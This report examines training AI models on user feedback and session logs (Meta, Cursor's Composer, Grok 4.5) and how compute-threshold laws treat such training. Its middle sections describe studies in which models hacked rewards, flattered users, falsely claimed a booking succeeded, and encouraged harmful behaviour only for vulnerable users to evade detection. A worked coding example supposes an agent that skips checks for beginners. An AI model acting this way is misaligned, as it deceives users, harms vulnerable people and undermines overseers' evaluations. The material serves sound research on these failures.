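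Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a model trained only to compare answers, so their zero point is arbitrary. The model converts a difference d between two scores into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that the higher-scoring answer is better. If the table shows raw scores, a typical baseline answer has about a 56% chance of being rated better than one from the aggressive version, which scored 0.25 lower, and about a 52% chance against the moderate version. The rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions.

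The aggressive version hacked the reward by saying goodbye far too often, sometimes in every turn when the user's messages made no sense. This happened because users often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

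But the goodbyes can account for only a small part of the gain. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 20,800 more messages per million. If each had twice the usual chance of a heart, this would add about 21 hearts, but the actual increase was 280. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the main change the researchers noticed when they read the responses. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

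Meta relied less on user reactions in another chat product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward. In the end, they used only two predictions of user behaviour, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. These predictions helped them select examples for fine-tuning. They call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

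Annotators' preferences didn't prevent overfitting either. On prompts from real users, a reward model trained on these preferences scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward.

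Optimising for engaging conversation may also make a model worse at programming. Version 7 scored 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, while the standard Llama model of the same size scored 86.0%. Version 7 came before the public launch, so ratings from the public can't have caused the gap.

### What people reward when they rate answers

Companies rarely publish enough to show which qualities users reward. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) studied this question with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chat models two years earlier, as part of a study with 1,500 participants. The researchers used the ratings from the earlier study to train two versions of a small Llama model, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one that also adapted to each person. The participants then talked to both models, the original model, and a version with a personal prompt, without knowing which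 was which.

They preferred the models trained on ratings, scoring the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original and the personal version 5.8 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. This was partly because the trained models wrote longer answers. A language model also graded every answer for several qualities on a scale from 1 to 10. The middle column below shows how much higher the trained models scored on average, and the last column shows how many rating points were associated with each extra point of that quality, after controlling for answer length.

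| Quality | Increase after training | Rating points per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Seeking a personal relationship | +0.63 | +1.11 |

Multiplying the columns gives rough contributions of 2.2 rating points from specific content, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. So people rewarded better answers, but training on their ratings also taught the model to flatter them.

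A friendlier tone can also make answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to be warmer raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief along with the question.

### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Researchers had warned of worse problems before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from users played by a language model. After each round of ratings, training made the best-rated answers more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

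In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as drug use and rated it highly if it encouraged the behaviour. The chatbot started as a safety-trained model that behaved well, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage harmful behaviour. The researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded this to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

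The reward favours treating the two groups differently because that earns high ratings from both. If the chatbot encouraged everyone, 98% of users would rate it badly, and if it encouraged no one, it would lose the high ratings from the other 2%. Treating the groups differently also makes the problem hard to detect. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

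The setting closest to a coding agent involved a travel booking. The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

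The simulated users are an obvious weakness, and Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. After reading a participant's real conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite of the four models only 40.1% of the time, while participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time. But the simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as strongly as the real ones did, so simulations seem to capture the general preference for agreement despite predicting individuals poorly.

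A partial replication by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, had mixed results. They adapted three of the settings and trained 11 open models with GRPO. Half of their simulated users rewarded harmful answers, so they did not test whether a model would find a group as small as 2%. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others. In the therapy setting, this difference tended to shrink as model size increased (rank correlation −0.84), but it tended to grow in general advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

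Larger models were probably more careful in the therapy setting because the prompt told them to act as therapists and said which users were vulnerable. In the advice setting, the only clue was that some users wrote as if they wanted approval, and larger models were likely better at noticing and exploiting this. Size alone did not prevent harm, since two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training did about as much harm in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies sell.

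### When developers approve of flawed code

A company can check user approval against better evidence in coding than in chat. Test results don't depend on how cheerful the agent's message is, and a developer who finds that an edit broke the invoices will revert it. The company also has a record of the agent's tool calls, so an automatic check can detect when the agent claims that tests passed but never ran them. However, the booking experiment suggests that an agent may respond to such a check by avoiding difficult requests, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

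If the company combines tests and approval in a weighted sum like Meta's, enough approval can make up for a failed test. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. Similarly, a coding agent's training could count the user's approval only if the tests pass. Approval then couldn't outweigh the tests, but this wouldn't help with flaws that the tests miss.

For those flaws, the signal depends on what users notice. Suppose the agent can write a complete fix, which users keep 80% of the time, or a shorter one that doesn't check for invalid discount codes. Users like short edits, so they keep this one 90% of the time if they don't notice the missing check, but reject it if they do. If they notice with probability q, they keep the shorter fix with probability 0.9(1 − q). When q is below about 11%, this is higher than 80%, so a reward for kept edits trains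 the agent to leave out the check.

Real developers do seem to miss flaws. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept a larger share of the agent's lines in sessions whose commits had about three times as many new security flaws per line. A reward for the share of lines kept would therefore have favoured the sessions with more flaws. But those sessions may have involved different users and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that less checking caused the flaws.

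There is also some evidence that training can make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead paid annotators, including on coding questions. A developer, who usually wants to get on with her work, may check answers less carefully than annotators whose job was to judge them.

When users ask a coding agent for an explanation, the company has no tests to check their approval against, much as with a chat model. If a developer has the wrong theory about a bug and the agent agrees with her, she may thank it and then waste an afternoon pursuing that theory.

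Behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide than ratings. Kirk and colleagues compared the model that people said they liked best with the one they wrote to first or wrote to most. The two matched in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four models. Committing code is a more serious decision than sending a chat message, so it may reveal more about what the developer thinks of the result.

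A coding agent could also learn to treat beginners and experts differently, because the project and the user's messages probably reveal how experienced she is. In the discount example, if beginners notice the missing check 5% of the time and experts 30%, beginners keep the shorter fix 86% of the time and experts 63%. The agent would earn the highest reward by leaving out the check only for beginners. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Eshuijs and colleagues tested programming, so it's unknown whether training on real users would produce this behavior. If it did, a company's engineers could easily miss it in tests they wrote themselves, because their prompts would look like those of experts.

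## Grok 4.5: Cursor's session logs as training data, and whose sessions may be used

Composer's live training uses each session within hours, while it is still on-policy. A company can also store sessions for months and train a new model on them as text, much as it would on public code. Cursor did this for Grok 4.5, which it released in July 2026 with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit. The training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

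### What a model learns from a stored session

To use a session this way, a company joins its parts into one long text: the request, the agent's messages and tool calls, the files it read, the test results and the user's replies. The model then learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is like Echo's, but it can cover the whole session:

L = −Σ mᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token of the session. The company sets mᵢ to 1 if the model should learn to produce that token, and to 0 if the token is only context.

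If mᵢ is 1 everywhere and the text is the checkout session, the model learns from the files what the web shop's code looks like. It learns from the test output what a failing test prints after a wrong edit, and from the developer's annoyed message that people object when an agent changes a function that other code uses. A model that can predict the objection may be better at avoiding the edit that causes it. But the model also learns to imitate the rounding edit, because the agent made that edit in the log. The company can prevent this by setting mᵢ to 0 for reverted edits or by leaving out sessions that went badly. It can also leave the mistakes in and rely on reinforcement learning to suppress them later.

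The data can be old or come from a different model, so a company can use every session it has stored, including those that used a competitor's model.

Cursor says its data let Grok 4.5 learn from both existing software and developers' interactions with agents. So the data probably included customers' code as well as their conversations with the agent. Cursor hasn't published how it selected the sessions or which tokens the model learned to produce.

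The amount is much larger than in the other cases. At 100,000 tokens a session, a trillion tokens is 10 million sessions. Echo's 50,000 examples would total 200 million tokens at 4,000 tokens each, or 1/5,000 as many. The number of sessions depends on whether Cursor counts repeated tokens, because an agent resends its growing context to the model at every turn. If a session's context grows evenly to 100,000 tokens over 50 turns, its requests contain about 2.5 million tokens, most of them repeated, and a trillion tokens would be only about 400,000 sessions. The higher number of sessions is more likely, because training on so many repeats would waste compute.

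Published experiments on imitating logged sessions are much smaller and have mixed results. Imitating successful sessions slightly improved Luo and colleagues' coding model, while copying chat responses from mostly older models made Kleine Buening and colleagues' model give much worse answers. Both results suggest that the quality of the logged work matters, but we can't infer much from them about training on trillions of tokens.

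### What the developers report about Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI gives the Cursor data much less prominence than Cursor does. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) mentions the data in a footnote, which describes "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve coding and agentic performance. The main text describes pretraining on public, internally generated and licensed data, followed by further training on selected data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

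The word "supplemental" suggests that the Cursor data came after the main pretraining. A post by Musk, reproduced by Backlist, supports this. He wrote that a 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok model had finished training, that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into supplementary training, and that reinforcement learning would begin within days. He called the model V9-Medium and didn't say that it would become Grok 4.5, but the description fits.

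SpaceXAI also says it trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Without knowing how long the run lasted, we can't tell how much compute the training took, let alone how much of it was used on Cursor's data.

The table shows some of the coding results, in percent, from SpaceXAI's model card. Other organisations ran several of the tests, and some of the competitors' figures are self-reported.

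| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.0 | 62.0 | 55.8 | 64.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 67.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 78.0 | 84.4 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | 29.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

Grok 4.5 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Fable 5. SpaceXAI did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*. Grok 4.5 cost $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8.

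Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 6.2 points on the first version of DeepSWE and lost by 6.0 points on the second. In the first version, each model ran in its own developer's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, while in the second all the models ran in the same simple harness. The result may have reversed because Grok 4.5 had become especially good at working with its own tools, which training on session logs might well encourage. But the tasks changed too, so the harness may not be the reason.

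None of these results show what Cursor's data contributed. To measure that, the developers would have to retrain the model with the Cursor data replaced by the same number of tokens of public code, then compare the two models. They could do this with a smaller model at a fraction of the cost, and may have done so privately when choosing the data mix, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

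Comparing Grok 4.5 with an earlier Grok doesn't answer the question either, because too much else changed. Cursor says the training also included research papers, difficult science problems and a great deal of reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Large groups of agents made these environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, Grok 4.5 scored 1,535 and Grok 4.3 scored 1,085. Coding session logs are unlikely to explain most of a gain that large on office work.

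Cursor left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of its results because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase accidentally got into the training data and gave the model an unfair advantage. Cursor says it doesn't know how large the advantage was and has removed the snapshot from the data for future models. The mistake shows that filters can miss even a company's own code when it trains on data at this scale.

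### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Cursor says much less about session data for the next two models. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026 and described it two days later as "an early look at what we can now build together" with SpaceX. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes that model's improvement to a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run, with more weight on problems that take many hours. The post doesn't mention session data.

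On DeepSWE v1.1, the three models scored 53.0%, 65.2% and 71.0%, although the harness may have differed between announcements. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench with tasks that take several hours, Grok 4.6 scored 20.3% and Grok 4.7 scored 37.6%. Cursor's data may have gone into both models, since Musk had written that there was "more to come". But the developers attribute the improvement from 4.6 to 4.7 to scale and simulation, and Cursor gave the same explanation for Composer 2.5's progress.

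### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in April 2026, and in June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. The sale closed on 14 August, according to Cursor (2026). On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, a name it already used for its own terminal-based coding agent.

Data was only one of several motives for the deal, so the price of tens of billions of dollars doesn't show what the session logs alone are worth. In an April statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts* (2026), SpaceX described combining "Cursor's leading product and distribution to expert software engineers" with its Colossus supercomputer. Fortune (2026) describes the goal as a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

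In *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the completion of the sale and 30 September. That is about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid roughly 13 times annual revenue for Cursor. A buyer might pay that for a fast-growing software company even if it could never train on its users' session logs.

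SpaceX also paid to keep the staff. Ehsan reports that SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in shares that employees receive only if they keep working there. SpaceX merged Cursor's product and machine-learning teams with its own after the purchase, according to ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026).

The claim that SpaceX bought Cursor for its data comes mainly from outside observers. Semafor points out that Grok models had been weaker than their competitors at coding and expects Cursor's "vast swaths of data" to help SpaceX catch up. Musk's post also mentions the data. However, SpaceX could benefit from the data without owning Cursor. The two companies had been training a model together for months when they announced the sale, and they released Grok 4.5 five weeks before the sale closed. Ownership does secure the supply of data,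 since a partner can end the arrangement or sell to someone else.

Cursor said its motive was compute. It expected access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. So each side had something the other lacked, and we can't tell from the price how much of it was for the logs.

### Which users' sessions a company may use

Cursor can train on a session only if the people and companies involved have allowed it. For the checkout session, the developer has agreed to Cursor's terms, but the code probably belongs to the web shop that employs her. If the agent used Claude, Anthropic's contract with Cursor matters too.

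Developers of coding tools usually treat individual and business accounts differently. Anthropic's consumer terms of August 2025, which also cover Claude Code, allow the company to train on an individual's sessions and keep them for up to five years if the user leaves the training setting on. GitHub introduced a similar opt-out for individual Copilot plans in spring 2026. Neither company applies these rules to customers on business contracts.

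Cursor had attracted developers partly through its zero-data-retention arrangements, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Under such an arrangement, a company doesn't keep prompts and outputs after answering a request, so it can't train on them later. The sessions used to train Grok 4.5 must therefore have come from users without this arrangement.

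None of these companies seems to publish how many users opt out. Even a high rate would leave a large product with plenty of data. Suppose 60% of sessions come from business accounts, which the company excludes, and 30% of the rest come from individuals who have opted out. The company can still use 28% of all sessions, so it needs about three and a half times as long to collect the same amount of data as it would from all sessions.

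But waiting doesn't bring in the missing kinds of work. Businesses have most of the very large, old codebases and the private tools that no public project uses. A model trained mainly on sessions from individual accounts learns from more hobby projects and new applications than its business customers work on. Dong and colleagues consider company-specific code the most valuable part of Tencent's logs, but for most companies, business terms would exclude that code from training. Tencent avoided this problem by training Echo on its own staff's work.

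Anonymising the data doesn't fully solve the problem for businesses. An individual's main risk is being identified, but a business may care more about keeping its methods private. Removing the developer's name and any passwords from the checkout session would protect her identity but leave the shop's discount rules in the code. SpaceXAI calls the Cursor data anonymised but doesn't explain what that involved.

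The effect of an opt-out also depends on what the setting controls. A coding tool can send code to a server, store it there and train on it, and a user who objects to one of these steps may not realise that the setting covers only a different one.

### The repositories that Grok Build uploaded

Grok Build was originally the name of SpaceXAI's terminal tool, before Cursor took it over. An independent researcher called Cereblab recorded the network traffic of version 0.2.93 of that tool and found that it uploaded the user's whole repository to cloud storage that SpaceXAI controlled. Playtech's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud*, a Romanian news report, recounts these findings from an investigation by The Verge.

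The upload included far more than the agent needed for its task. It contained the project's full Git history, including passwords and keys that developers had deleted from the current version. Cereblab also recovered the contents of a file that the agent had been told not to open. An agent working on the checkout page might need four files, but this tool would also have uploaded the invoicing code and every earlier version of both.

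Grok Build had a setting that let users opt out of having their data kept for training, but it did not stop their code from being uploaded. The setting covered only what the company kept or used. A user who opted out could have wrongly believed that her repository was still only on her own machine.

After Cereblab published the results, SpaceXAI's servers began sending an instruction that disabled the upload. Cereblab repeated the test and no longer saw the repository leave the computer. Musk promised that the company would delete everything it had collected, but no independent audit has confirmed that it did. It's also unknown how many projects the company received or how long it kept them.

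The evidence for the uploads is fairly strong, since Cereblab could observe them directly and they stopped when the servers sent the new instruction. There is no comparable evidence that SpaceXAI trained a model on the repositories. The uploads are also not evidence of how Cursor handled data, because the two tools were separate at the time.

### Two questions about Cursor's own data

In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, for SpaceX while the purchase was still pending. In the weeks before the August launch, Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem, and staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training.

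This shows that people inside Cursor took the possibility seriously enough to investigate, but not that SpaceX received confidential data or trained on it. The timing matters because the two were still separate companies, and a customer who had trusted Cursor with her code had not necessarily agreed to share it with SpaceX. After the teams merged, the same data could reach SpaceX's model developers without leaving the company, so customers now depend more on internal rules and the wording of their contracts.

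The other question concerns Origin, a code-hosting service that Cursor launched on 17 August, three days after the sale closed. In *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, Constantin (2026) reports that Cursor switched Origin on by default for paid plans and had not yet published data terms for it. Customers can connect their GitHub repositories to Origin, which then shows those repositories next to projects hosted by Cursor.

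A hosting service could provide different training data from an editor. An agent session contains only the files the agent opened, while a host stores the whole project and its history, which shows whether a change was still there a year later. That would help with one weakness of Composer's live reward, which misses problems that appear after the first hour. There is no evidence that Cursor has trained on Origin's repositories, but without published terms, customers couldn't tell in August whether it was allowed to.

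### Outputs from other companies' models

Even if every user consented, Cursor would face restrictions from other model developers. Its customers can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so many of the stored sessions contain those models' outputs. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and developers often prohibit it when the resulting model would compete with theirs. Training Grok to predict Claude's tool calls from session logs would be distillation, even if the logs were collected for another purpose.

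Whether Cursor may train on the tax fix also depends on its contract with the company whose model wrote it, even if the developer owns the fix and is happy for Cursor to train on it. Large partners often negotiate their own terms, so that contract may be stricter or looser than the public terms. Cursor and its suppliers haven't published their contracts.

Cursor could discard the sessions in which a competitor's model did the work. Discarding those that used OpenAI's models might remove little data. When OpenAI announced its withdrawal, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. If stored tokens followed the same proportions, Cursor would lose 100 billion of two trillion tokens. The share was probably different in earlier years, however, and Claude may account for much more, since Semafor describes Cursor as one of Anthropic's biggest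 customers.

A less wasteful option is to keep these sessions but set mᵢ to 0 for the competitor's tokens. The new model would then still learn from the user's messages, the files and the test results. But this doesn't remove everything the competitor's model wrote, because users commit much of its code to their projects. When an agent reads that code in a later session, the log may not show that the competitor's model wrote it. Any company that trains on recent software has this problem to some degree.

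Neither Cursor nor SpaceXAI says whether it removed other companies' outputs from the data for Grok 4.5. This doesn't show that they broke a contract, since they may have filtered the sessions or had permission to use those outputs. Sessions with Composer or Grok don't raise this issue because the developers own both models. Every customer who switches to them therefore adds to the data that SpaceX can use without asking a competitor.

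### OpenAI's planned withdrawal

On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI raised the question of trust in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI also said it would not provide Cursor with future models, including the upcoming Astra.

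OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. One example was Twitter, which Musk had bought and which is now part of SpaceX. The other was xAI, now SpaceXAI, which Musk admitted in court had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of misusing its models.

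OpenAI may have had other reasons too. Musk had sued OpenAI, and a jury had rejected his case in May, so relations were already bad. OpenAI also sells a competing coding agent, Codex. Anthropic sells one as well, but its co-founder Tom Brown said it would keep increasing the compute for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which may have made it more reluctant to end the relationship.

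The withdrawal never took effect. OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access on 12 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the renamed editor. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026).

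OpenAI says the agreement contains stronger protections for how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made it possible. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), or the details of the protections. The protections might bar SpaceX from storing OpenAI's outputs at all, or only from training on them. The difference matters for code that OpenAI's models write into customers' projects, because a ban on storing outputs in logs would not stop a later Grok from reading that code during an ordinary session.

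## Whether training-compute rules count learning from users

OpenAI's contract limits what one company may do with another's outputs, whereas the main laws on advanced AI apply to a model once its training compute passes a threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify using training compute because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

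When a model learns from its users, a rule could be based on the compute used to update the weights, the compute used to serve the customers whose sessions became rollouts, or the value of the data in those sessions. Training compute clearly includes the updates, but whether it includes the serving depends on each rule's wording. Counting operations does not measure the value of the data.

### Two estimates

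Tencent's Echo is at the small end. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 50,000 examples. If the average example has 2,000 tokens, one pass over the set takes

6 × 6.7 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The model's earlier training on 500 billion tokens of code took about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as the Echo training. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 GPU runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a single GPU could do the Echo training in a little over two hours.

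Cursor's live training of Composer is much larger than Echo's. Jackson and colleagues report "billions of tokens" per cycle and a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. If each cycle uses 5 billion tokens and the model has 32 billion active parameters, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives for Composer 2's base model, the update would take 6 × 32 billion × 5 billion = 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 240 times as much as Echo's. Serving the same tokens to customers would take another 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a third as much as the update.

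If the loop never stopped, it would complete 1,752 cycles a year and use 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on updates alone. This is an estimate for a loop like Composer's, since Cursor hasn't published the exact number of tokens or said that it runs the loop all year. No single cycle is large compared with the original model's training, so the total depends on adding up the cycles.

### The European Union's rules

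The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission treats a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content.

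According to the Act's recital 111, an explanatory passage, the computation counted toward the higher threshold includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On a strict reading, training on live user interactions would not count, because it begins only after deployment.

The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, under which providers should generally "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Anything a provider does to its model after the main pretraining run, even after release, is treated as work on the same model, and the provider should track compute throughout the model's life. This can be reconciled with the recital, because each new checkpoint has its own deployment and the updates that produced it came before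 that deployment. The updates therefore probably count toward training compute, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Whether the compute used to serve customers counts is less clear. It doesn't count toward the 10²³ threshold, for which the Commission includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training, including data they discard. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

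A customer's session with Composer partly fits this description, since the model wrote much of it, the session isn't public, and Cursor trains the next checkpoint on it. The guidelines don't mention customer sessions. A regulator could argue that Cursor would have to count the same rollouts if it had generated them in simulation, and that they benefit the model in the same way. Cursor could reply that it ran the sessions to serve its customers and would have run them anyway. In the Commission's example, the provider needed the compute only to produce training data.

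The total depends most on whether the compute used to serve discarded sessions counts. Suppose a Composer-like model started from a base model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which the guidelines would include in its total. If only updates counted, the model would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about three years. If serving the sessions it trained on also counted, it would pass the threshold after a little over two years. If Cursor served 50 billion tokens in each cycle, trained on 5 billion of them and had to count the compute for serving all 50 billion, the model would pass the threshold after about eight months.

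Some parts of learning from users clearly don't count. The Commission excludes evaluations, so Cursor could ignore the compute it uses to test each checkpoint. It also excludes the training of reward models, such as Meta's predictor of love reactions. It does not say whether a developer must count private data that another company's model generated, such as customers' sessions with Claude that were used to train Grok 4.5.

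### When a company modifies another company's model

The rules differ for a company that builds on someone else's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Under the guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

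Suppose again that the original took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the live loop would use in about a year. Any further pretraining and simulated reinforcement learning would also count towards the third, so Cursor would reach it sooner. If Cursor had to use the lower of the two fallback values, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, the live loop alone would pass it in about a week.

However, the guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. If each five-hour update were a separate modification, it would take about 1/5,000 of the original's compute, and the company would never become the provider, however many updates it made. Adding up the updates makes more sense, because the Commission chose the threshold to identify models that have changed significantly. But the Commission's rule that later development belongs to the same model covers only work by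 the original provider or on its behalf.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which the governor signed that September, covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), interprets both laws as counting cumulative compute.

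So live updates count in both states, and the wording is clearer than the EU's. But the Composer-like loop would take about 60 years to use 10²⁶ FLOP. Therefore, the updates affect coverage only for models already close to the threshold. A model that passed the threshold in pretraining is covered regardless of later updates.

Neither definition mentions inference. Compute for reinforcement learning could reasonably include generating the rollouts, since the method can't work without them. When the rollouts come from serving customers, the purpose of the compute is less clear, as in the EU. Rollouts took 89% of the operations in the simulated training described in *Divergent Paths*. If a developer could get the same rollouts from customers and didn't have to count the compute used to serve them, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 1.1 × 10²⁴. A developer near the threshold would then have a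 reason to move training from simulation to live use, although customers don't provide the repeated attempts that simulation does.

Both laws may not apply to companies that build on another developer's frontier model. They define a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. This seems to exclude a company that adds a year of live training to another company's model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold that would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. The live loop would have taken about 18 years to reach that threshold.

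Code-completion models may also fall outside these laws, however much compute is used to train them. Both states' laws cover only models designed for general output. The Commission similarly says that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A lawyer could make the same argument for a model that only completes code.

New York amended its law in March 2026 and will enforce it from 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The stricter duties for "large" frontier developers now apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year, as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that this test replaced one based on compute. Revenue probably reflects the size of a user base better than training compute does, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed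 the compute threshold.

### MIRI's draft international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has proposed much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

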